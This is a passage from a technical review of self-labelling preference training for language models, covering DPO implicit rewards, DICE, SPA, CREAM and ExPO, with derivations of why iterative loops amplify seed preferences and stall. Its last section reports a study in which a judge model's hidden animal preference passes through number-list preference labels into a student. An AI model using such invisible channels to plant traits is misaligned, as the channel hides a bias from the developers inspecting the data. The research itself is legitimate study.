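Yuan, Li and colleagues tested reranking on mathematics. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and marked each solution as right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained four copies of the model on these labels, one with DPO and three with other losses. To rerank solutions on a 500-problem test set, they gave each solution the score of its worst step. Without reranking, the three models that wrote the test solutions solved 9.6% (Mistral 7B), 44.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 63.2% (Llama 3.1 70B) of the problems. They report that all four copies were strong rerankers and beat six openly available reward models, as well as their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels each step by sampling many continuations. Collecting Math-Shepherd's labels took 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model on whole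 answers.

Two of their findings are relevant to chat models. The copies that reranked well did not get better at solving problems, and only the weakest reranker, trained with KTO, did, so a model that scores answers well does not necessarily write better ones. Leaving out the reference model reduced accuracy little or not at all, and would halve the computation needed for scoring. This may not carry over to open-ended answers, where the plain log-probability of a whole answer falls with every token and so favours short replies. Scoring an answer by its worst step avoids that problem.

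*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a chat model's DPO reward to improve the answers of other, larger models. The reward was the log-ratio of the probabilities that Zephyr-7B-beta and its untuned version gave the text. The larger model wrote several short chunks of text, and the search kept the partial answers with the highest ratios and continued from those. Best-of-n, which reranks finished answers, is the special case in which the chunk is the whole answer and the search keeps only one. The chunked search can drop a bad start early, so its results are probably better than best-of-n's with the same amount of compute.

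Scoring candidate answers with small chat models raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.4 to 37.9 for Llama 3 70B Instruct and from 16.0 to 20.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The small models win only about 10% of comparisons. The scorer needs only the text of the candidates, so the method also works for large models whose weights and probabilities are private. These gains are good evidence that a DPO reward learned by one model contains some information about the quality of other models' answers.

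Yuan, Li and colleagues train their scorer on right and wrong solutions, and Zhou and colleagues steer a different model from the one that supplies the reward, so neither study reranks a chat model's answers by that same model's DPO reward. The closest evidence is DICE's labelling step, where the implicit reward, without a length penalty, strongly favoured Zephyr's longer answers. Reranking by this reward would probably return the longest answers too often, so a developer would need to add a length penalty like DICE's.

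## What can a model learn from labels it made itself?

After the first DPO round, the model labels its own pairs and receives no further judgement from people or other models unless developers replay some of the seed data. Each new label is calculated from the answers and two sets of frozen weights, so it is unclear why training on these labels should improve the model. Chen and colleagues leave a theory of this to future work. The derivation below, which is not a published result, uses DPO's exact solution to work out an idealised version of this training loop.

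### The ideal case

Call the model before preference training π_init and the model after the first DPO round π₀. The derivation rests on three assumptions:

- DPO reaches its exact optimum in every round.
- β stays the same from round to round, as it did in the DICE and SPA experiments.
- The new pairs cover every possible answer, and the labels are random draws. The answer with the higher implicit reward wins with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model, rather than every time.

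DPO then recovers the reward behind the labels, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. If r_t is the implicit reward that labels round t, and the previous model is the reference for training, the round ends with

π_t ∝ π_{t−1} · exp(r_t/β),

where ∝ means equal after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. In round 1, both DICE and SPA use r₁ = β log(π₀/π_init), so β cancels and

π₁ ∝ π₀ · (π₀/π_init) = π_init · (π₀/π_init)².

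In round 2, DICE's moving reference compares π₁ with π₀. That ratio is again proportional to π₀/π_init, so the round multiplies the probabilities by the same factor once more. SPA's fixed reference compares π₁ with π_init and multiplies them by the square of the factor. In general,

π_t ∝ π_init · (π₀/π_init)^k, with k = t + 1 for a moving reference and k = 2^t for a fixed one.

If π₀ is the exact solution for some reward r under the penalty β, then π_t is the exact solution for the same r under the weaker penalty β/k. With β = 0.1, two rounds with a fixed reference have the same effect as training once with β = 0.025. The loop moves the model further towards the preferences in the seed data but adds no information about them.

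Consider a prompt with three possible answers, of which the first DPO round favoured A and discouraged C.

| Model | k | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_init | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| π₀ | 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Ratio π₀/π_init | | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Round 1, either reference | 2 | 0.673 | 0.280 | 0.047 |
| Round 2, moving reference | 3 | 0.727 | 0.252 | 0.021 |
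| Round 2, fixed reference | 4 | 0.768 | 0.222 | 0.009 |

The first DPO round left B's probability unchanged, but B still loses ground afterwards because A's growing share has to come from somewhere.

The ranking of the answers by implicit reward never changes. The implicit reward measured against the previous model is the same in every round, up to a constant, and after k rounds the reward measured against π_init is k times as large. If people would prefer C to B, the loop still lowers C's probability from 10% to below 1%, and nothing in the loop can reveal the mistake.

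With a fixed reference, the labels also become more confident each round, even though there is no new evidence. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward gives A a 52.2% chance of beating C in round 1, 54.4% in round 2 and 58.7% in round 3. With a moving reference, the chance stays at 52.2%.

#### Winner-and-loser labels

DICE and SPA always label the higher-scoring answer the winner instead of drawing the label at random, which discards the size of the margin. In 1,000 comparisons at β = 0.1, random labels would give A about 505 wins over B and 522 over C. Hard labels give A all 1,000 wins in both cases, so DPO can't recover from them that A's advantage over C is larger than its advantage over B.

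Hard labels also remove the optimum that the derivation assumed, because when one answer always wins, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. How far a round moves the model therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps. Chen and colleagues stopped after 300 steps, and Kim and colleagues after one pass over the data. The formula for k gives the direction of each round's change but not its size. It still implies that the ranking comes from the seed data, because hard labels are computed from the same ratio.

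### Fixed or moving reference

In the ideal case, the choice of reference changes the speed of the loop but not its direction. In practice, each round changes the model in a slightly different way, and the two references then produce different labels. The fixed-reference reward is the sum of the changes from all rounds so far:

β log(π_{t−1}/π_init) = β log(π₀/π_init) + β log(π₁/π₀) + … + β log(π_{t−1}/π_{t−2}).

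The moving-reference reward is the last term alone, and SeRA's blend keeps part of the earlier terms.

To compare the two references, Kim and colleagues started from their model after one round of SPA and ran a second round with labels from different sources. They turned off the noise handling so that only the labels differed. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results.

| Source of the labels in round 2 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
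|---|---|---|
| Model before round 2 | 10.57 | 11.89 |
| Implicit reward, original model as reference | 15.08 | 19.56 |
| Implicit reward, previous model as reference | 13.73 | 17.66 |
| External reward model PairRM | 13.57 | 13.72 |
| Log-probability, no reference | 12.83 | 12.35 |

In the ideal case, the fixed reference moves the model further with random labels, since k is 4 instead of 3. With the hard labels that SPA uses, both references would produce identical labels and identical models. The 1.35-point gap must therefore come from answers that the two rewards ranked differently, or from chance. The fixed reference probably did better because it retains the change learned from the 2,000 seed pairs, the only labels from outside the loop.

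Each row is a single training run, and results vary a good deal. When Kim and colleagues repeated two rounds of SPA with three random sets of seed pairs, the length-controlled win rates were 16.23, 13.77 and 16.38. The runs in the table share a seed set and a starting model, which removes much of this variation, but 1.35 points is still weak evidence. DICE's results don't settle the question either, because it hasn't been tested with a fixed reference.

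Removing the reference had a larger effect. The raw win rate rose by only 0.46 points without it, compared with 7.67 with the fixed reference. One likely reason is that plain log-probability favours short answers, which GPT-4 tends to rate lower.

Using the log-probability as the reward can also undo DPO's changes. Suppose DPO changed the probabilities of A, B and C from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.45, 0.3, 0.25), raising C and lowering A. One ideal round with the implicit reward gives (0.398, 0.295, 0.307), which moves further in the same direction. One round with the log-probability squares the probabilities of π₀ and renormalizes them, giving (0.570, 0.254, 0.176), which makes A more likely than before preference training.

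Even so, using no reference produced half of the length-controlled gain seen with the fixed reference (2.26 of 4.51 points). Some of SPA's improvement may therefore come from further DPO training on the model's own answers, regardless of the labels. A run with random labels would show how much, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

### The same effect without training

If the loop only weakens the KL penalty, developers could get the same result without generating or labelling anything. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that models aligned to the same reward with different penalties are geometric mixtures of the reference model, π_init, and any one of the aligned models, π₀. Their formula, π_init · (π₀/π_init)^λ, rescaled, matches the result of the ideal loop with λ in place of k. To use it, they run both models and combine their next-token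 logits, as SPA's detector of doubtful labels does.

To test this token-by-token approximation, Liu and colleagues trained T5 models with β = 0.1 to summarise Reddit posts, then compared extrapolated models with models retrained from scratch at the corresponding penalties. Their win rates agreed well, even for λ between 2 and 10, where the combined logits lie outside the range between the two models being combined. Some values of λ above 1 beat the original model, which implies that its penalty had been too strong. Weakening the penalty can therefore raise win rates without new preference data.

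Their other experiments tested incomplete rewards. In a toy task that rewarded summaries only for being the right length, raising λ increased the reward but made the summaries worse. With Zephyr, λ = 10 produced text with words run together. In the ideal case, k would reach 8 after three rounds with a fixed reference and after seven with a moving one.

Combining logits doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes training a single model to match the combined next-token distribution (distillation) and repeating this over several rounds. With λ = 2 and the original reference kept throughout, the exponent would double each round, as in the ideal fixed-reference loop. This method doesn't use winner and loser labels, so it preserves the sizes of the margins.

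#### Extrapolating the weights

A cheaper method changes the weights directly. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, call it ExPO. If θ₀ are the weights before preference training and θ₁ the weights after it, the new weights are

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀).

This would match the ideal loop at k = 1 + α if the logits changed in proportion to the weights. They do so only roughly, and Liu and colleagues found that combining weights performed worse than combining logits. ExPO needs no training, but its developers chose α by scoring answers to a separate set of prompts with an external reward model, so the method uses a little outside information through that one number.

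ExPO is a useful baseline for self-labelling because its experiments overlap with those of DICE and SPA. Zheng, Wang and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B-beta, DICE's starting model, and to models much like SPA's, trained with the Zephyr recipe on a small part of UltraFeedback. The table compares ExPO with the basic labelling loops of DICE, without its length penalty or replay, and SPA, without its noise handling.

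| Starting model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta, all labels | ExPO | 13.2 → 14.0 | 10.2 → 11.1 |
| | DICE's bare loop, one round | 12.69 → 13.32 | 10.71 → 15.37 |
| Zephyr recipe, 5% of labels | ExPO | 9.1 → 14.7 | 5.0 → 11.5 |
| Zephyr recipe, 3.3% of labels | SPA's bare loop, three rounds | 9.03 → 14.41 | 7.68 → 19.91 |

ExPO and the loops produce almost the same length-controlled gains, under a point for the model trained on all the labels and between 5 and 6 points for the models trained on few. This would be expected if the bare loop mainly amplifies the first DPO round, because a model trained on 2,000 pairs has moved only a short way towards the preferences in those pairs and has a lot to gain from going further. Raw win rates rose more with the loops, probably because the loops lengthened the answers more.

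The comparison is only suggestive, since different groups ran the evaluations, and ExPO's gain did not always shrink as labels increased. With ExPO, a model trained on 20% of the data rose from 12.9 to 21.3, while one trained on all the data with the same recipe rose from 17.3 to 20.2. The model trained on 40% gained only 2 points. Zheng, Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts, especially a preference for length, because its answers got much longer even at small values of α.

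They also report that UltraFeedback's winners average 319 tokens and its losers 277. Chen and colleagues describe the same dataset as almost unbiased in length. The 42-token gap is small next to the thousand-character gap in DICE's first self-labelled pairs, but any preference for length that the model learned from the seed data grows by the same factor k as everything else.

In SPA's experiment without seed labels, the log-ratio between Mistral's instruction-tuned and base models was enough to improve the instruction-tuned model by 1.45 points over three rounds. This doesn't fit the view that the loop only amplifies. Zheng, Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the weights of the same two models, and the resulting model's answers got lower reward-model scores than the instruction-tuned model's. They suggest that instruction training doesn't consistently move a model towards human preferences.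 The log-ratio may still have been good enough to compare two complete answers, even though pushing every token further in its direction made the text worse.

### Where further gains can come from

The ideal case assumes that π₀ already contains an exact reward for every answer to every prompt. Real training falls short of that, so a loop can still improve the model.

#### Learning across prompts

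A DPO round on a few thousand pairs changes a model's behaviour on prompts it never saw, but unevenly. The log-ratio for any one new answer combines what the model learned in general with noise specific to that text. When the model is then trained on thousands of self-labelled pairs in a single pass, it probably learns what the labels have in common more easily than the noise. Training can therefore average out random errors, but not shared ones such as a preference for longer answers.

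Kim and colleagues varied the number of seed pairs while keeping the unlabelled prompts the same. The table gives length-controlled win rates after DPO on the seed pairs and after two further rounds of SPA.

| Share of UltraFeedback used as seed | DPO | SPA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 7.85 | 10.36 | 2.51 |
| 1.7% | 7.68 | 12.36 | 4.68 |
| 3.3% | 9.03 | 16.23 | 7.20 |
| 10% | 11.37 | 18.52 | 7.15 |

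The supervised fine-tuned model scored 7.58, so DPO on the two smallest seed sets had almost no visible effect. SPA still gained 2.5 and 4.7 points from them. The seed pairs must have changed how the model ranked answers more than what it wrote. The gain grew with the seed set up to 3.3%, although the number of new prompts and rounds stayed the same. Training on new prompts extended the preferences the model had learned from the seed, and it had learned less from fewer than about 2,000 pairs.

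The gains are also smaller for stronger models. After DPO on the seed pairs, SPA raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 24.17 to 25.03 and that of Phi-3 (14B) from 27.70 to 28.77. Llama 3's raw win rate rose by more than 9 points, so much of its change was probably in response length.

#### Likely bad answers

Chen and colleagues argue that sampling from the current model exposes mistakes that a fixed dataset misses. They assume each prompt has one best answer and every other answer is worse. DPO can bring its loss on a single pair to zero by reducing the losing answer's probability to zero, without having to lower the probability of any other bad answer.

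If the model gives a bad answer probability p, and that answer never appears as a loser in the dataset, the best answer's probability is at most 1 − p, however long training continues. If p is 0.9, the model gives the best answer at most 10% of the time. When the pairs come from the model itself, an answer with a high p will almost certainly appear among the samples, and training can then lower its probability. With DICE's sixteen samples, an answer with a probability of 20% is missing only 3% of the time. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing 85% of the time, but it also does less harm.

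The argument has two gaps. It treats each answer separately, but a neural network that learns to avoid one bad answer usually also becomes less likely to give similar ones, so a fixed dataset can correct mistakes it doesn't contain. More importantly, it measures quality by the true preferences, as Chen and colleagues note, but the loop relies on the implicit reward to mark the bad answer as the loser. If the implicit reward scores that answer highest, sampling it more often only gives the loop more chances to reinforce it.

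In the ideal case, the moving-reference loop gives the same model as retraining on the seed pairs with a reset reference, a baseline that Chen and colleagues call offline DPO with a new reference. Both multiply the probabilities by π₀/π_init in each round. The loop's advantage in practice must therefore come from something the ideal case leaves out, such as better coverage. For Zephyr, though, one round of the bare loop did no better than one round of offline DPO, so fresh answers alone brought no advantage.

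In Sun and colleagues' experiments, fresh answers labelled by a separate model, PairRM, helped Llama 3 and Zephyr. Covering the model's frequent answers thus seems to matter mainly when the labels are good enough to show which of those answers are bad.

#### Information from outside the loop

A self-generated label always agrees with the implicit reward that produced it, but a replayed seed label can disagree, and training on it then moves the model back toward the seed preferences. In the ideal case, π₀ would already fit the seed pairs exactly, and replay would make no difference. Zephyr's gain from replay alone suggests that π₀ did not fit them exactly, or that self-training had begun to undo what the model learned from them. Replay can directly correct only the errors that show up on seed prompts.

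DICE's length penalty also adds outside information, namely a developer's judgement that longer answers aren't necessarily better. The penalty can change the ranking of two answers, which the loop alone never does in the ideal case. This may be why the penalty helped Zephyr much more than the loop alone did.

A length penalty also carries over between rounds. Suppose developers use a moving reference and subtract *a* per character from the log-ratio in both round 1 and round 2. In the ideal case, the change from π₀ to π₁ already contains the first penalty, so the second round's labels penalise each character by 2*a*. If *a* stayed fixed, the preference for short answers would grow every round. Chen and colleagues avoid this by searching for a new penalty in each round.

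### A theory of self-rewarding without a reference model

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* presents what it calls the first rigorous guarantees for models that train on their own scores. As in DICE, each round samples two answers per prompt from the current model, scores them and trains a new model with the current one as the reference. But the reward is the plain log-probability log π_t(y|x), and the loss fits the size of the reward difference between the two answers, not just which one scored higher.

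The analysis tracks the model's condition number κ, the average over prompts x of 1/π_t(y*|x), where y* is the model's most likely answer to x. If the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, κ is 2. If it spreads its probability thinly over many answers, κ is very large.

The first theorem concerns a single round with n pairs. For any self-rewarding algorithm, there is a difficult case in which the share of prompts where the new model gives its top answer at most a 50% chance is at least roughly

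√(κ₀ log|Π| / n),

where κ₀ is the starting model's condition number and |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. When κ₀ is about as large as n, one round can fail on a constant share of prompts. A model that spreads its probability so widely rarely draws its own best answer in the sample.

The main theorem covers T rounds. It assumes that the model class contains the exact solution of each round's objective. It also needs two constants that hold for every prompt and every round. The minimum confidence c is the lowest probability that any of the models gives its top answer, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of at most 1 − δ is then no larger than about

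(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

apart from logarithmic factors. The second term in the brackets depends on the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper concludes that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start, first by making the model consistent with itself and then by learning efficiently from samples.

#### What the bound is worth

The theorem controls the model's confidence in its own top answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to a question every time fully satisfies it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* acknowledges that the early rounds don't aim to fit an external true preference, and its later rounds receive no outside preferences either. The guarantee would matter for answer quality only where the most likely answer tends to be right. This is plausible for problems with a short, checkable answer, and the paper cites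 reports that log-probability rewards can outperform trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

Its evidence that more rounds help is also weaker than the formula suggests. Because c is the lowest confidence over all prompts and rounds, including the start, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The second term in the brackets is then never larger than the first, even after one round. Running more rounds can at most halve the bound, and the theorem ignores constant factors of that size. Defining c this way also assumes that the model's confidence never collapses, which is part of what the theorem is meant to explain.

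The bound is too loose to be useful for long answers. Even if a model gives every token of its top answer a 90% chance, a 300-token answer has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Bringing the bound below 1 would then take trillions of pairs per round, but DICE and SPA used between 8,000 and 30,000.

#### What carries over to the implicit reward

In the long run, an ideal loop that uses the log-probability as its reward concentrates probability on the answer that was most likely at the start, while one that uses the implicit reward concentrates it on the answer whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor.

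The steady rise in confidence doesn't carry over either. In the example where DPO lowered A from 0.50 to 0.45 and raised C to 0.25, three further ideal rounds with a moving reference take the probability of the top answer to 0.40, 0.37 and then 0.44. The rise comes only after C has overtaken A. A model learning to prefer an answer it used to give rarely must become less certain before it becomes more certain. Under a theory that equates improvement with growing confidence, that initial drop would count as getting worse.

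The theory also allows much larger steps than DICE or SPA. Its condition on the KL penalty makes sense if β is the weight of the penalty, as in the paper's loss. β must then be at most about 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, that limit is 0.01. Because the reward is not multiplied by β, one exact round at that limit would raise every probability to the power of 101 before rescaling. One ideal round of DICE or SPA multiplies the original model's probabilities by only the square of the ratio π₀/π_init. The one-round limit still applies to other self-labelling methods in a looser form, because each can compare only the answers its own model samples.

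## Why do the gains stop after two or three rounds?

Chen and colleagues ran DICE and the prompted judge for a third round, and scores fell for both methods on both models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with raw win rates in brackets. The last row shows SPA on Mistral 7B, starting from DPO on 2,000 seed pairs.

| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
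|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, Zephyr | 12.69 (10.71) | 19.03 (17.67) | 20.71 (20.16) | 14.02 (15.30) |
| Prompted judge, Zephyr | 12.69 (10.71) | 15.36 (17.81) | 14.14 (17.89) | 13.95 (17.23) |
| DICE, Llama 3 | 18.20 (15.50) | 25.08 (25.77) | 27.55 (30.99) | 20.61 (26.18) |
| Prompted judge, Llama 3 | 18.20 (15.50) | 20.30 (21.31) | 21.80 (22.42) | 16.86 (19.78) |
| SPA, Mistral | 9.03 (7.68) | 11.88 (12.95) | 16.23 (19.94) | 15.39 (21.13) |

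In DICE's third round, Zephyr lost 6.69 points, 83% of what it had gained in the first two rounds, and Llama 3 lost 6.94 points, 74% of its gain. With the prompted judge, Llama 3 ended below its starting score.

SPA's scores after two and three rounds are comparable because they come from the same base model, the same number of seed pairs and the full method. The drop of 0.84 points between them is too small to count as a decline, since a score near 16% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The raw win rate still rose, and the two-round average over three draws of seed pairs was 15.46, almost the same as the three-round score. Kim and colleagues write in one caption that the win rate improves consistently, but elsewhere they say they stopped at two rounds for Llama 3 and Phi-3 because they had seen no improvement beyond that. SPA therefore levelled off, while DICE fell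 sharply.

In all three implicit-reward runs, the raw win rate rose relative to the length-controlled one with every round. For Llama 3 under DICE, the raw rate was 0.7 points higher after round 1, 3.4 after round 2 and 5.6 after round 3. For SPA, the gaps were 1.1, 3.7 and 5.7. So the models' answers probably kept getting longer, despite DICE's length penalty. Longer answers can explain only part of DICE's fall, because its raw win rates also dropped by almost 5 points on both models.

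Chen and colleagues call the drop a known problem and cite two other methods, self-rewarding and SPPO, that improved for only three rounds. Those three rounds correspond to two of DICE's, because DICE starts after a round of DPO. But the self-rewarding results that Yuan and colleagues published show no decline, since the model's win rate was still rising in the last round.

### Errors that cancel and errors that grow

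In DICE's first round, the implicit reward's preferences differed from GPT-4o's on about 30% of pairs. The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the errors share a pattern.

Random labelling errors weaken the preference that a model learns from DPO, but they rarely reverse it. Suppose 100 training pairs all test one preference, such as whether an explanation should include an example, and the labeller gets a random 30 of them wrong. DPO fits the reward margin that makes the labels most probable. Here that margin is log(70/30) ≈ 0.85, which gives the right side a 70% chance. With only ten errors, the margin would be 2.2. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that wrong labels outnumber right ones among 100 pairs is below one in 10,000.

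Errors that the labels share don't cancel out. If the labeller favours longer answers, its labels are wrong in the same direction whenever the shorter answer is better, and the model carries this preference into the next round's labels.

The ideal loop from the previous section shows how fast such an error can grow. If the odds of a wrong answer over the better one are 1.67 before preference training and 2.0 after the first DPO round, that round multiplied the odds by 1.2. The loop keeps reapplying that factor, so two rounds of self-labelling raise the odds to 2.88 with a moving reference and 3.46 with a fixed one.

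This alone would produce a steady decline, but the measured win rates rise first. They probably stop rising because, where the model's preference is correct, the better answer's probability gets close to 1 and has little room to increase. Suppose the first DPO round got the preference wrong on 30% of prompts, as in the example above, and right on the other 70%. On those 70%, the better answer's odds start at 1 and triple each time the loop applies the change. The table shows the odds of the wrong answer on the 30% and the average probability of the better answer across all prompts.

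| Model | Wrong answer's odds, moving | Wrong answer's odds, fixed | Better answer overall, moving | Better answer overall, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first DPO round | 2.00 | 2.00 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| After round 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| After round 2 | 2.88 | 3.46 | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| After round 3 | 3.46 | 7.17 | 75.9% | 73.7% |

By round 2, the model gives the better answer more than 96% of the time on prompts where it ranks the answers correctly, so further rounds add almost nothing there. Its errors on other prompts can still grow a lot. The average peaks at round 2 with a fixed reference model, and at round 3 with a moving one before falling to 75.5% in round 4.

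The numbers in the example are invented, and real gains and errors don't divide so neatly. Even so, going by the example, DICE's third round should have changed little because DICE uses a moving reference, but that round wiped out most of the gains. Amplified errors from the first DPO round are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause.

### Narrower samples, drift and repeated prompts

As a model becomes more confident in its answers, its samples become more alike. On the 70% of prompts in the example, SPA's two samples would differ in quality 37.5% of the time in round 1, 18% in round 2 and 2.4% in round 3. DICE's sixteen samples would stay varied for longer, with at least one answer of each kind on 99%, 81% and 44% of those prompts in the same rounds. When all the samples are equally good, the label depends on accidental differences in wording or length. These percentages are calculated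 from the example, since neither the SPA paper nor the DICE paper reports how varied the samples were in each round.

A second possible cause is drift away from the seed data, which matters most with a moving reference. DICE's round 3 labels reflect only what round 2 changed. If each round's change has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous one and the errors are independent, those labels have a correlation of only 0.8² = 0.64 with the reward learned from the seed pairs. The fixed-reference reward, which sums the changes from all rounds, has a correlation of 0.89 with that seed reward. A fixed reference therefore retains more of the seed preferences, but in the ideal loop it also amplifies their mistakes faster. Kim and colleagues compared the two references over only one round, which is too short to show which effect is larger.

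A third possible cause is the reuse of prompts. DICE uses the same set of about 10,000 in every round, so by round 3 the model has already trained on UltraFeedback's answers to them and then twice on its own. Chen and colleagues suggest that using different prompts in each round might reduce the drop, but they don't test this. SPA used new prompts each round and its performance levelled off instead of collapsing, which fits the hypothesis, but SPA also differs from DICE in its reference model, number of samples and seed data.

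Repeated DPO can damage a model even when the labels are good. Zephyr, for example, collapsed after a second round of offline DPO on GPT-4's labels. Resetting the reference each round also lets the model move further from the original, because the KL penalty measures distance only from the model that began that round.

### Do successive models rank answers the same way?

*CREAM* (Consistency Regularized Self-Rewarding Language Model; Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of how self-labelling breaks down. It used versions of Llama 3 and Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters, each first given supervised fine-tuning on 3,400 human-written examples. In each of two rounds, the latest model wrote five answers to every prompt, and the researchers paired the best with the worst according to the implicit reward, with the original model as a fixed reference. They split 21,000 prompts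 equally across the rounds, so no round reused old prompts.

Unlike DICE and SPA, this loop uses no labelled preference pairs. Its first labels measure what fine-tuning on 3,400 examples changed, as in SPA's experiment without seed labels.

The table gives the average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and school mathematics. Answers are scored by exact match, so length alone doesn't raise the score. The constant-softening row uses CREAM's loss (explained below) with a hand-picked setting. The external labels came from a separate reward model, InternLM2, supplemented with the correct answers to the tasks' training questions.

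| Labels | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward alone | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Implicit reward, constant softening | 80.89 | 81.29 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
| Implicit reward, CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| External reward model and answers | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

Before the first round, Llama 3 scored 80.24 and Llama 2 scored 49.35. The plain loop lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 1.35 points in the first round and 7.92 in the second, and fresh prompts did not prevent the collapse. External labels raised its accuracy by ten points overall, so Llama 2's own labels were the problem.

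Llama 3 behaved differently. It lost only 0.28 points in the second round of the plain loop but 0.97 with external labels, mainly because its mathematics score fell from 80.82 to 76.04. A second round can therefore hurt a stronger model even when most labels should be correct.

Wang and colleagues checked whether successive Llama 3 models ranked the same five answers alike. In the ideal loop with a fixed reference, the ranking never changes. They counted how often two successive models ranked the same answer best and the same answer worst, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. For the plain loop, the rate was 3% between the fine-tuned model and the model after round 1, and 12% between the models after rounds 1 and 2. So successive models would usually have chosen different training pairs.

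The CREAM paper also reports Kendall's τ, which is the number of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the plain loop, τ was −0.22 and −0.08, slightly below the zero expected by chance. The Spearman correlations reported for the same rankings are 0.36 and 0.50, which are mathematically incompatible with those values of τ, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong. By both measures, however, CREAM's models are more consistent.

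#### Softening labels by the rate of agreement

Wang and colleagues argue that the loop goes wrong by forcing a confident choice between answers of similar quality. To prevent this, they add a term to the DPO loss that pulls each predicted preference towards 50%. With weight λ, the term adds the ordinary loss and the loss on the reversed pair:

L_DPO + λ(L_DPO + L_reversed) = (1 + λ)L_DPO + λL_reversed.

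Dividing by 1 + 2λ gives C·L_DPO + (1 − C)·L_reversed, where C = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ). This is label smoothing with a target probability of C for the winner. C equals 1 when λ is zero and falls towards 0.5 as λ grows.

CREAM sets C from the data. The latest model and the one before it each rank the five answers, and C is the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order, or (τ + 1)/2. If they agree on seven of the ten pairs, C is 0.7. In the first round, the earlier model is the original model, whose implicit reward is zero for every answer, so CREAM ranks the answers by the log-probability it gives each one instead.

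Soft labels restore the limit on the reward margin that hard labels remove. With a soft label of C, the loss is lowest at a margin of log[C/(1 − C)], which is 1.0 for C = 0.73 and 2.4 for C = 0.92. Training pulls larger margins back toward this value, so one round can't push a mistaken preference arbitrarily far.

However, the algorithm averages C over all prompts before using it, so every pair in a round gets the same softening, whether or not the two models agree on it. CREAM therefore can't single out the doubtful labels as SPA tries to do, and can only adjust how much it softens the whole round. The constant-softening row in the table tests how much this adjustment matters by using the best fixed value from a grid between 0.1 and 0.9 instead. In round 2, the constant gained 9.87 points over the plain loop for Llama 2, compared with 10.43 for CREAM. For Llama 3, it gained only 0.58, compared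 with 2.66 for CREAM.

Consistency is also weak evidence of quality. Successive models can rank answers the same way because little changed between rounds, or because both favor longer answers. Wang and colleagues report that CREAM's rankings were more accurate than the plain loop's, both on its own answers and on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, but no method exceeded about 70% accuracy.

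If the previous model shares the latest one's errors, a separate reward model should be a better check. Wang and colleagues tried this for one round, and it helped only the weaker model. Average accuracy was 50.2 instead of 48.8 for Llama 2, and 81.6 instead of 81.7 for Llama 3.

There is also a proof that the loop converges without the softening term. The labelling step picks the labels that minimise the loss for the current model, the training step lowers the loss for those labels, and the loss can't fall below zero. But the loss measures how well the model agrees with its own labels, so it can converge while accuracy falls. Llama 2 lost nine points of accuracy in the same loop.

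### A hidden preference over two rounds

Developers can see when the winners in a dataset are longer than the losers, but some biases leave no visible trace in the answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels can carry such a bias and whether it grows with repetition. The prompts asked the student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to continue a list of numbers, and it wrote five continuations for each. A second copy of the model served as the judge.

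The judge computed the log-probability of each continuation twice, once with an instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats, and once without it. The score was the difference between the two, which has the same form as an implicit reward. The highest-scoring continuation became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. The student then trained on these pairs with DPO, or on the winners alone with supervised fine-tuning. For comparison, another copy trained with winners and losers swapped. The researchers then asked the models for their favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions, and repeated the procedure with the trained students as the new starting point.

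The table gives the difference in preference for the target animal between the normally trained model and the swapped one.

| Animal | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 13.34 | 8.24 | 1.22 | 1.92 |
| Lion | 13.24 | 9.58 | 2.26 | 3.72 |
| Panda | 1.36 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 1.92 |

Number lists that never mentioned animals shifted the student's stated preference for cats and lions. Inspecting the training pairs would not reveal this kind of bias. According to the paper's abstract, such traits strengthen over repeated rounds, but only the supervised fine-tuning results support this. With DPO, the method that bootstrapping uses, the effect shrank in the second round for all three animals.

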